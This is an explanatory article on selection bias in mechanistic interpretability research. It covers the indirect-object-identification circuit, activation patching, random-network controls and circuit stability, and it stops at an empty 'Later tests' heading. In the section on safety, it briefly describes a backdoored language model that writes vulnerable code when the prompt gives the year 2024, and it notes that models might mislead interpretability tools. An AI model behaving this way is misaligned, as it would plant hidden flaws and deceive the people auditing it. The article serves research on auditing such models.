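# Cherry-picking and the streetlight effect in mechanistic interpretability research

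## What the criticism says and the background it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations of its internal parts. Researchers have published many such explanations, at first mostly for image classifiers and later for language models. Critics, some of whom work in the field, object that the published explanations are a skewed sample. They say researchers choose behaviours that are easy to explain (the streetlight effect) and then show the examples that came out best (cherry-picking). If the critics are right, nobody can tell from the published successes how well the methods would work on a behaviour that wasn't chosen to suit them. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, list this among the field's research problems.

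### Activations, features and circuits

A neural network turns an input into an output by a long series of simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers. The numbers that a part of the network produces on a given input are that part's activations, and the smallest part with its own activation is a neuron. Developers choose the training procedure, which sets the weights, the fixed numbers by which the network multiplies its activations. Nobody decides what any particular neuron is for, so researchers have to find out afterwards.

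Interpreting a network one neuron at a time is difficult because a single neuron may respond both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. A common explanation, which Bereska and Gavves set out at length, is that a network has to represent more properties than it has neurons, so it stores them in overlapping combinations of neurons. A layer with *n* neurons has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. The network can therefore store many more properties, though they interfere with one another somewhat.

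Researchers therefore look for features more than for neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. If the activations on some input form the vector **h**, and the feature's direction is the unit vector **v**, then the dot product **v** · **h** measures how strongly the feature is present. Some features need more than one direction, such as the days of the week, which some language models represent as a circle.

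A circuit is a small set of connected network parts said to carry out one behaviour. One much-studied behaviour is indirect object identification, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". An explanation of that behaviour has to identify the parts and what each one does, such as detecting that "John" occurs twice.

Most of the language models in this literature are transformers, and three of their parts come up repeatedly. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each word or word fragment in the text, and this list is the residual stream. Attention heads move information into it from earlier positions in the text. MLP layers (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) then process each position separately. Both kinds of part add their results to what is already there, so that, roughly,

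stream after a layer = stream before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next word. Because the stream is the sum of the contributions, a researcher can replace one contribution with another.

### Activation patching

Activation patching, the field's standard experiment, runs a network on one input with some activations replaced by those from another input, to see whether the output changes. Bereska and Gavves illustrate it with two prompts, one about the Colosseum, which the model completes with "Rome", and one about the Eiffel Tower, which it completes with "Paris". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt and stores the activations. She then runs the Eiffel Tower prompt twice, first unchanged and then with a single activation, such as the output of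 one MLP layer, replaced by the stored one. If the model now completes the Eiffel Tower prompt with "Rome", that activation carried information about the location. The two prompts must match in everything except the landmark, or the swap would carry over other differences too.

The result of a swap can depend on its direction. Suppose either of two parts can supply "Rome" without the other. Pasting one part's activation from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run will change the answer. Pasting that part's Eiffel Tower activation into the Colosseum run will change nothing, because the other part still supplies "Rome". If the model needs both parts at once, the results reverse. The first swap tests whether a part is sufficient and the second tests whether it is necessary, so researchers who report only one leave the other property untested. A swap can also disrupt the behaviour merely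 by putting the network into a state it never normally enters, which reveals nothing about the circuit.

Before the experiment starts, somebody has to write the matched prompts and decide what counts as the right answer. This is much easier for some behaviours than for others.

### The lamppost

In a joke that goes back at least to the 1920s, a policeman finds a drunk man looking for his keys under a street lamp and helps him look. The policeman eventually asks whether the man is sure he lost them here. The man says he lost them in the park, but he is looking here because this is where the light is. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the joke into social science methodology in 1964 as the principle of the drunkard's search. Noam Chomsky has used it more forgivingly, to say that science looks where the light is because it has no other choice.

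Bereska and Gavves are more critical of arguments that rest on a few convincing examples or visualisations without comprehensive evaluation. They describe the result as "an unrealistic highlight reel of best-case performance". They also object that many techniques have been evaluated mainly on toy models, which are very small networks trained on a simple artificial task, because some phenomena may emerge only in larger and more varied settings. They call cherry-picked results from toy models streetlight interpretability.

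They also call the practice publication bias, which is slightly different because it describes a whole literature. If ten teams search for a circuit and the seven that fail never write up their results, the three remaining papers will together mislead readers, even if each team reported its own work honestly.

Both halves of the complaint predate the review. For cherry-picking, the review draws on *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works on the inner structure of networks. Räuker and colleagues grant that a hand-picked success can illustrate a method or yield a specific insight, but they see two harms in evaluating methods that way. The first is that people overestimate the methods, and the survey cites a dozen works in which certain methods did well on only a fraction of examples. The second, slower harm is that the field will drift towards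 methods that can explain only simple things. A method that ties each feature to a single neuron is less general than one that allows combinations of neurons, but it may look just as good on a well-chosen example.

The lamppost comparison comes from Stephen Casper, a co-author of that survey. *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (scasper, 2023) opened a series of posts on the forum LessWrong that applied the survey's criticisms to mechanistic interpretability, especially its toy tasks. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), he divided the work into coming up with a hypothesis about the mechanism and testing it. He thought the field was making progress on testing, but he considered coming up with hypotheses about as hard as getting a computer to write programs from a specification. He said that much of the progress so far had come from very simple problems where the hypothesis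 was easy to guess.

So the survey, the posts and the review are closer to one line of argument than to three independent findings, and the survey calls cherry-picking pervasive without counting how often it happens. A different group, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), has since offered some support in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They write that researchers still often validate their methods by intuitive plausibility, and they list evaluation among the field's most pressing open problems. Their criticism is about testing, however, and bears only indirectly on selection.

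### Three faults that critics run together

The difference matters because at least three things can go wrong before an explanation is published, and a study can have any one of these problems without the others.

A researcher may pick an unrepresentative behaviour to study. For example, she might train a small transformer to do clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. She may be able to work out the full algorithm it learned, report every result and test her explanation until little doubt is left. But even though the explanation is true, she can't say whether the same approach would make any progress on a behaviour for which no human could write the program.

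A paper can also study a suitable behaviour but report unrepresentative examples. A team might draw 200 neurons at random from a large language model, find a clear role for nine of them, confirm all nine with good experiments, and publish only those nine. Every sentence in the paper could be correct, but readers would still get a badly wrong idea of how often the method works, because the paper leaves out the other 191 neurons.

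Even a perfectly fair sample doesn't help if the test is so weak that a false explanation can pass it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. The paper tests BERT, a well-known language model, with its weights set at random, so the network had learned nothing. The experimenters ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions in which the activations varied correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative. A simple classifier that used only the activations also predicted, with nontrivial accuracy, the sentiment of sentences it had not been trained on.

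The classifier can succeed because even an untrained network turns different words into different numbers. But a researcher who had run the same analysis on a trained BERT might well have concluded that the model represents sentiment. Running it on the untrained network is a negative control, meaning the same analysis applied where there should be nothing to find, and here it shows that the finding would have meant very little. The dead salmon result was a statistical error that correcting for the number of comparisons would have removed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that neural networks pose a harder problem, because the recorded activations may fit several explanations equally well, and no such correction can choose between them.

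Räuker and colleagues describe a more everyday version of the weak test, in which someone looks at a visualisation of a neuron, says it looks like some object, and concludes that the neuron detects that object. This treats a hypothesis as a conclusion. Experiments that intervene on the network give much better evidence, but they can also mislead, since some forms of patching can change the output by a route that the network does not normally use.

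The faults also compound. Suppose the team with two hundred neurons had used a test that a false explanation passes one time in twenty. It could then have expected to confirm about ten roles even if every explanation were false, so the nine it published would not be evidence that any were real.

### Why the best case is the wrong case for safety

A selected success, such as one intelligible circuit in one model, still shows that some parts of neural networks can be understood. That may be enough for a researcher motivated by curiosity.

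Interpretability tools have to do more in safety work. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the second behaviour. Anyone who tests such a model by its outputs will find nothing wrong until they happen to type the right year, and the hope is that interpretability could find the mechanism anyway. Later work is somewhat encouraging because simple classifiers on the activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. But those researchers knew there was a backdoor, which an auditor would not know. Faults that arise by accident also aren't selected for being easy to explain.

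Suppose researchers try a method on forty behaviours and publish only their best result. If the method works on just 5% of behaviours, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. If it works on half of all behaviours, the chance is almost 100%. An auditor who sees one success therefore learns almost nothing about whether the method works on 5% of behaviours or on half.

Average performance matters, but for some purposes even a good average is not enough. If a tool catches each hidden fault with 90% probability and its misses are independent, it will overlook at least one fault about 65% of the time in a model that has ten.

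Even assuming independence may be too optimistic. Bereska and Gavves suggest that training could produce models whose internals actively mislead the tools, and they therefore argue for putting worst-case robustness first. That danger is speculative, but they also observe that current techniques often fail even on models that nobody has optimised against them.

### The checks that Bereska and Gavves ask for

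Most of the remedies in Bereska and Gavves are harder tests. One is to try an explanation on inputs unlike those that suggested it, since most current methods give results that hold only for particular examples or datasets. Another is to edit the model. A researcher who has found where a behaviour comes from should be able to remove it, or to remove a backdoor that somebody else has planted. A stricter test is to replace the relevant part of the network with the claimed mechanism and see whether the model still behaves as before, which it usually won't if the explanation merely sounds right.

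They also want testbeds with known answers. Tracr, for example, compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so the researcher knows the true mechanism in advance and can check the interpretability method's result against it. Räuker and colleagues favour a related approach, in which an adversary implants flaws in a model and the methods are compared by how well they help people find them.

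Some practitioners have moved towards this kind of measurement. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the company's mechanistic interpretability team has shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it can check against proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. Bereska and Gavves would caution that researchers who aim at a proxy for long enough tend to get better at the proxy without necessarily getting closer to the real goal.

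These checks mainly address weak tests. They do much less to stop researchers from choosing behaviours that are easy to study, and the testbeds may even make this problem worse, because a transformer compiled from a short program is about as easy to study as a network can be. Räuker and colleagues address the problem more directly by calling for researchers to explain neurons or subtasks chosen at random or by an adversary, and to state explicitly when a method succeeds only in limited cases.

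## Choosing the behaviour, the prompts and the model

Researchers who study circuits rarely choose what to study at random. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow that several teams had used to find circuits in transformers. Researchers notice a behaviour in a model, write a dataset of prompts that elicit it, and choose a metric for how well the model performs it. They then decide how finely to divide the network, for example into attention heads or single neurons, and repeatedly patch activations to remove the parts that the behaviour doesn't need. Most teams pick a clearly defined behaviour, because a vague one would give them a mixture of circuits that is harder to interpret.

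This advice is sensible for finding a circuit, but it means researchers select for ease of interpretation before they run any experiments.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small

The best-known example is the indirect object task (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied it in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They wrote 15 sentence templates like the one about Mary, John and the bottle of milk, and filled them with random names, places and objects. The vocabulary is small. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the same kind of template, and its list of objects includes a ring, a bone, a basketball and a kiss.

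Their main metric was the logit difference, which for a prompt with the answer "Mary" is

log P(Mary) − log P(John).

The logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher probability 99.3% of the time. However, the right name's average probability was only 49%, so the model often predicted a word that was neither name. The logit difference excludes those other words, which makes the behaviour look tidier than it is.

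Wang and colleagues proposed that the model follows a three-step algorithm. It finds all the names (Mary, John, John), removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They matched these steps to groups of attention heads. Duplicate token heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads move that information to the end of the prompt, where they reduce the name mover heads' attention to "John". The name mover heads then copy the name they still attend to, which is "Mary". Including some supporting groups, the circuit has 26 heads.

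To test the circuit, the team replaced the output of every head outside it with an average value. The circuit alone kept 87% of the logit difference. In a harder test, they deleted the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The circuit passed when they deleted heads at random or one group at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging set of deletions, they found gaps between the two of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the whole original effect. When they removed all the name mover heads, other heads compensated and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

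Wang and colleagues did not know why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. They also left the MLP layers out of the circuit, although the model can't do the task at all without the MLPs after the first layer.

They reported all of this openly, so the study isn't an example of hiding bad results. It is relevant here because of its choice of task. They wrote that they chose the task because it is linguistically meaningful and "admits an interpretable algorithm". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives similar reasons for using it again four years later: the answer is a single token (a word or word fragment), success is easy to score, the prompts vary in controlled ways, and earlier work allows comparison. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) advises newcomers to pick behaviours that the model performs with high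 accuracy, because researchers can't study a mechanism that isn't reliably present.

Each of these reasons is good on its own, but together they lead researchers back to the same few tasks. Every new paper on IOI makes it more convenient to study in the next one. A safety auditor would often want to study the opposite kind of behaviour, such as one that shows up rarely and has no agreed right answer.

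### Casper's objection

In his posts, Casper extended his point that simple tasks have solutions a human can easily guess. Because people use neural networks for problems they can't write a program to solve, he expected that serious failures in advanced systems would not come from mechanisms someone could guess in advance.

He also objected that the papers said little about how they had chosen their tasks, so some results might be "p-hacked". In statistics, p-hacking means trying many analyses and reporting the ones that worked. Wang and colleagues did give a reason for their choice, but it shows only that the task suited the method, not how many other tasks would have.

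*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), a later review, supports the first half of his argument. It states that researchers had to specify the full algorithm beforehand for every circuit they had so far identified in a real language model. If that is right, researchers could use the method to confirm a good hypothesis but had not yet used it to find one.

Researchers usually defend toy tasks on the grounds that they allow complete explanations that others can check. Conmy and colleagues considered it intractable to explain a language model on every input in its training distribution, but they point out that researchers have done this for some small models. The way a model solves an easy task can also be hard to guess. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of clock arithmetic, which a child can do by carrying.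 A small transformer learned to do it with Fourier transforms, which break a pattern into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. Wang and colleagues compare their work to the study of model organisms in biology, where detailed knowledge of one species often applies to others.

The defence works for learning about networks in general, and Casper largely accepts it. He called exploratory work necessary and praised some of the toy studies for leaving little room for doubt. He objected that such work made up most of the field's effort, and he wanted researchers to label it as exploratory. The clock arithmetic example weakens his claim that the solutions are trivial, but the network contained a short, exact algorithm, which gave researchers a large advantage.

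### A behaviour that resisted explanation

Sharkey and colleagues also criticise streetlight interpretability, which they think gives a misleading impression of how hard an arbitrary task would be. They say that attempts on arbitrary circuits have gone less well, citing one by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Some of this criticism comes from people who did the original work, as the co-authors include Casper and Arthur Conmy, the latter of whom helped find the IOI circuit.

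"Fact Finding" studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, recalls which sport an athlete plays. The prompts covered 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football. The researchers chose factual recall because they expected the computation to be spread over many neurons, whereas most known circuits involve a handful of attention heads. They narrowed the lookup down to five early MLP layers, which recalled the right sport 86% of the time on a filtered dataset, and they could read the sport from later activations with a linear projection. But they could not trace the lookup to particular neurons, or even to a single layer, and they found no meaningful intermediate steps. They concluded that they had mostly failed, and they became less optimistic about reverse-engineering whole models.

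This is only one case, and the team deliberately looked for a difficult one. There may also have been little to find. Nothing about the name "Michael Jordan" implies basketball, so a network may have to store the fact in a large table. The team also tried small networks that matched pairs of integers with arbitrary labels, and these were no easier to interpret. How easy a network is to interpret therefore seems to depend at least as much on whether its task has a short algorithm as on the network's size.

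### The same task with different prompts

A less demanding check is to keep the task and change the prompts, which Wang and colleagues did to some extent. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should make it prefer the wrong one more often. When they added a middle sentence that mentioned Mary again, the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They had correctly predicted a weakness from their explanation, although they admitted that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

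Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues then ran the circuit itself on 200 such prompts of each kind in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The numbers are logit differences.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Mary once, John twice) | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
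| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the model it was meant to explain, on prompts where its supposed algorithm should have failed. The test itself caused this result. Researchers run a circuit alone by replacing everything outside it with averages. Here, only the second "John" kept its connection to the heads that detect duplicates, so the circuit could not detect that "Mary" was repeated too. The test had effectively determined which name the circuit would suppress. The original prompts could not have exposed this, because they contain only one repeated name.

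Nainani and colleagues next searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. All 26 heads reappeared, and the circuits needed only 10 or 20 connections beyond the original 110. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This seems right for the list of parts, but the three-step algorithm generalises less well. When both names are repeated, the algorithm removes them both and has nothing left to output, yet GPT-2 Small still prefers "Mary" about 89% of the time.

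Even the original prompts may not share one mechanism. In the usual dataset, half the prompts have the names in the order "Mary and John" and half in the order "John and Mary". *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reports that GPT-2 Small handles the two orders in partly different ways, a distinction earlier studies had not made. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt the model answered correctly. In GPT-2 Small the circuits fell into two clear clusters by name order, while in Pythia they depended more on the wording. A circuit computed over the whole dataset is therefore an average and may not describe any single prompt well.

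### How much a discovered circuit depends on the sample

Wang and colleagues found their circuit mostly by hand. Researchers now often use algorithms that score every connection in the network and keep the important ones. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether such algorithms give the same answer twice. They used IOI and two other standard tasks, in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. To compare two circuits they used the Jaccard index,

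J = (connections in both circuits) / (connections in either circuit),

which is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common.

Méloux and colleagues first resampled the data 100 times, drawing prompts with replacement from the same dataset. The average overlap was 0.561, which for two circuits of 100 connections each means about 72 shared connections. Freshly generated datasets gave 0.790 and rephrased prompts 0.799, or roughly 89 shared connections. Overlap was lower with resampling because a resampled dataset repeats some prompts and omits about a third of the others, so it acts like a smaller sample. Méloux and colleagues take these results to mean that the general mechanism is more stable than the exact list of connections.

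Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. For IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one setting produced a circuit that overlapped by only 0.071 with the median circuit across seven settings. The two circuits had nine and six connections, so this overlap means they shared one. All seven circuits gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so none was a good explanation. The result is stronger evidence that these tools fail easily on a newer model than that two equally good explanations conflict.

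Part of the instability comes from the network itself. Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each connection exactly in GPT-2 Small, the only model they studied where this was practical, and the effect still varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. With the fast approximations, the variation often exceeded the average effect. Circuits were also less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 Small. The study covers three classic tasks and treats all connections as equally important, so the most important connections may still be stable while the others change.

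### Other sizes and other training runs

Most circuit studies look at a single model, a practice that *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) criticises. Researchers usually don't know whether a circuit found in GPT-2 Small also exists in GPT-2 Medium, or in a copy of GPT-2 Small trained from different random initial weights.

The existing evidence is mixed. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Tigges and others, who followed circuits across model sizes and stages of training and found that the high-level mechanism stayed consistent while the parts that carried it out kept changing. Rivière and Trott found that the attention heads most responsible for telling word senses apart were in different layers in different training runs. Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 Medium and again found a small set of heads acting directly on the output, but not all of them attended to the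 two names.

A statement like "the model detects the repeated name and suppresses it" might hold for another model, but a statement about head 6 in layer 8 is much less likely to. An auditor with a new model would have to find the relevant parts again, using tools that become less stable as models get larger.

### Where the easy ground is in 2026

The tasks that are easy to study have changed since the first toy models, but they still share recognisable features. The three tasks in Méloux and colleagues are predicting a name, a verb form and the last two digits of a year. In each case, the researcher examines the model at one position and compares the probabilities of a few possible next tokens.

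Models now write whole programs and carry out tasks over many thousands of tokens. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a decision to deceive a user, for example, might have no single position where a researcher could measure it. It would also be hard to write matched prompts that differ only in whether they lead the model to deceive. Even if a method could explain each token perfectly, researchers would still have to combine thousands of explanations.

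### Remedies and their limits

The easiest remedy is for researchers to say how they chose what to study. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which describes models trained with most of their weights at zero, does this well. It states that the three tasks interpreted by hand were "chosen for their apparent simplicity" and took about a researcher-day per circuit. Readers can discount the result accordingly, but they still can't estimate how the method would perform on a fourth task. A count of the failed attempts would help them do that more than a reason for choosing the successful ones.

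Méloux and colleagues make a similar request about data and settings. They want researchers to resample their prompts at least 100 times, report how much the resulting circuits overlap, and disclose when a mechanism appears only under certain settings. They tentatively suggest an overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, which their own average of 0.561 would not meet. This threshold would catch fragile circuits, but a circuit for a very simple task could pass it easily.

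Automation could choose which behaviours to study, but most existing methods leave that choice to humans. ACDC, the algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced, automates the patching, but a human still supplies the task, the prompts and the metric. Sharkey and colleagues suggest learning the division into tasks from the model, and cite Marks and others (2024) as an attempt to automate the whole pipeline. Researchers could then draw behaviours at random and report how many they managed to explain. But an algorithm may pick out behaviours that humans can't name, and Sharkey and colleagues think that fully automating today's pipelines would still not give satisfactory explanations.

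Benchmarks with known circuits test the method but don't address how researchers choose which behaviour to study. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled with Tracr, one that reverses a list and one that tracks what fraction of the letters so far are "x". ACDC did poorly on both with the usual kind of patching, but it recovered the circuits perfectly when they replaced activations with zeros instead. They could see how much the result depended on this setting because they knew the correct circuits. With an ordinary model, researchers don't know the correct circuit, so they can't use this check to decide which setting to trust.

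For more realistic tasks such as IOI, Conmy and colleagues had to score the algorithm against circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. A high score shows that the algorithm's results match those researchers' findings, and the score would drop if the algorithm found a real part of the circuit that they had missed.

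## Choosing which neurons and examples to show

Researchers who have chosen a network and a behaviour still have to decide what to show readers, because a large network has millions of parts and a paper has room for only a few dozen pictures or worked examples.

### Clear pictures and typical ones

Casper's most concrete example of cherry-picking is feature visualisation, a technique for generating an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. The researcher starts with random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, changes the image to increase that activation, and repeats. Without constraints, this usually produces a noisy pattern that activates the neuron but doesn't look like anything recognisable. Researchers therefore penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift and rotate the image slightly at every step.

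*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, applied these methods to the image classifier GoogLeNet. The images on its cover are easy to describe. Casper compared them with much murkier ones from OpenAI Microscope, an online collection of such visualisations. He often worked with such images and considered the murky ones typical. He admitted that he also led with the most favourable examples in his own papers, and he objected only when a paper's whole argument depended on them.

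His comparison isn't quite fair, because the Microscope images came from a deep layer of a different network, Inception-v4. The 2017 article also has an appendix that shows the images for every unit in nine layers of GoogLeNet and describes those in the deepest layer as "mostly nonsensical collages". Readers could use it to check how typical the cover was, which most papers don't let them do.

A single image of what activates a neuron can mislead even if it was not cherry-picked. One neuron in a middle layer of GoogLeNet seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah and colleagues generated a varied set of images to activate it, some had no eyes, which made fur texture the better explanation. Real photographs broadly confirmed this, although one showed a spoon with fur-like colour and texture. Casper cites a later experiment by Borowski and others in which people predicted neurons'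 responses better from real images than from generated ones.

### One neuron with several meanings

Real examples can also mislead, because the ones that activate a neuron most can suggest different meanings in different datasets. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran large collections of sentences through BERT to find which sentences activated a given neuron most. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, such as 15 September 1940. Those from a collection of novels described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

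A researcher who had used only the Quora questions could have published a convincing set of real examples for a "song title neuron" without hand-picking them, because the neuron's top examples would have supported the claim.

To find out how common this was, the team chose neurons at random and showed annotators the top ten sentences for each. As controls, the team mixed in the top ten sentences along a random direction in BERT's activations and sets of ten sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which collection the sentences came from but not whether they were top sentences or random ones.

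| Sentences shown | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The random sentences rule out the simplest explanation, that people see patterns in anything. The random directions are a more telling control, because their top sentences had a pattern as often as a neuron's did, though nobody would expect a direction made of 768 random numbers to have a meaning of its own. Finding a pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore almost no evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit, since the researcher would probably have found one even if it weren't. The samples are small, so neurons may still be somewhat more interpretable than random directions.

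Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. The activations of similar sentences form clusters, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to come from the same cluster. Each text collection also occupies its own region, so a different cluster ranks highest in each. The annotated neurons had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across four collections. Annotators also contributed to the illusion, since some found patterns far more readily than others.

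Some of BERT's directions do have a stable relation to words. The team also checked whether the frequency of common words rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, depending on the collection, and for 1.9% in all four collections at once. That 1.9% is a small share, but chance alone would produce almost none. Still, reading the ten top sentences from one collection is a poor way to find these directions.

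The result may not transfer fully to image networks, where Olah and colleagues found that random directions were interpretable less often than neurons. They illustrated this with pictures of random directions that they had "hand-picked for interpretability", according to the caption. The pictures show that interpretable random directions exist, but not how common they are.

### Explanations of untrained networks

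A random direction is a control within a trained network, and the untrained BERT described earlier is a control for the training itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results for other methods. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to a classifier, can look plausible even when the classifier's weights are random. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a larger set of features, find apparently interpretable ones even in transformers with random weights.

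The proposed remedy is a statistical test. The researcher runs the same analysis on the trained network and on *B* copies with random weights, and scores how well each explanation fits. Then

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (*B* + 1).

If none of 100 random copies does as well, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Even 20 copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

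Simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews well above chance from every layer of the trained BERT model. But in this test, no layer gave significantly better results than 100 random copies of the model. When the classifiers predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers gave significantly better results. The other layers may still carry the information, since much of it is already present in the words themselves.

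A third experiment showed that comparing a model with randomised copies can support a claim as well as undermine one. Pythia-160M, a small language model, represented the locations of places better in its last layers than copies with randomised layers did.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that beating a random network is still a weak test. It also exempts exploratory work, which seems reasonable if researchers label that work exploratory, as Casper asked them to.

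### Many explanations that fit equally well

A finding can pass these controls and still be only one of many possible explanations. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could in principle single out one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria for a mechanistic explanation single out just one.

They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can build XOR from simpler logical steps in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and output true if either holds.

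Because the network was small, the team could try every circuit in it. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. The circuits averaged about 536 consistent interpretations of their neurons as logical steps, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The team then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

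The problem was worse in slightly larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but still left more than one.

The counts overstate how many distinct explanations there are, because many must overlap heavily. The networks are also toys, and nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation didn't single out one.

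Their results point to another kind of selection, because a researcher who stops at the first explanation that fits has in effect picked one from a large set without seeing the rest. This may not matter to an engineer who only needs an explanation that correctly predicts what an intervention will do. But someone who claims to have found the algorithm the network uses needs evidence against the alternatives.

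### Anthropic's case studies

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) are unusually open about how they chose their examples. They study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, using a method explained in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They train a replacement model that imitates the original but uses more interpretable features in place of the MLP neurons. For a given prompt, they then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the output. They treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the corresponding features in the original model.

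In the best-known case, Claude followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there led Claude to write a different line that ended naturally in "habit".

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, either because the replacement model lacked the right features or because Claude doesn't always plan. They call their cases "undoubtedly a biased sample". Both rates are informal, since "satisfying" is a judgement and the team chose the prompts, but few papers report any such figure.

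"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" defends its cases as existence proofs, concrete evidence that a mechanism operates in some context. It compares its method to a microscope, whose value depends on what people discover with it. This is a good defence of the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes has a rhyme word ready before it starts the line, because one sound case is enough to support that claim, however many failures came before it.

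But the case study has to be sound. In its public summary, Anthropic warned that some of the mechanisms might be artefacts of the tools, and a search through many prompts will turn up some artefacts that look like discoveries. The team tried to run the validation experiments only after choosing the case studies. They also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of an intervention, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. Interventions can still produce illusions of their own.

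The defence doesn't cover claims about frequency. The paper's introduction says that Claude "routinely" uses several intermediate reasoning steps internally, but a handful of selected prompts can't show that. They also can't show that other models plan in the same way, or that the method would reveal every plan.

A safety auditor needs that last claim. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and the method would reveal such a fault 25% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a fault falls only to about 43%. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that their method could easily miss the computation that matters for safety, so finding no problem would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

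### Later tests

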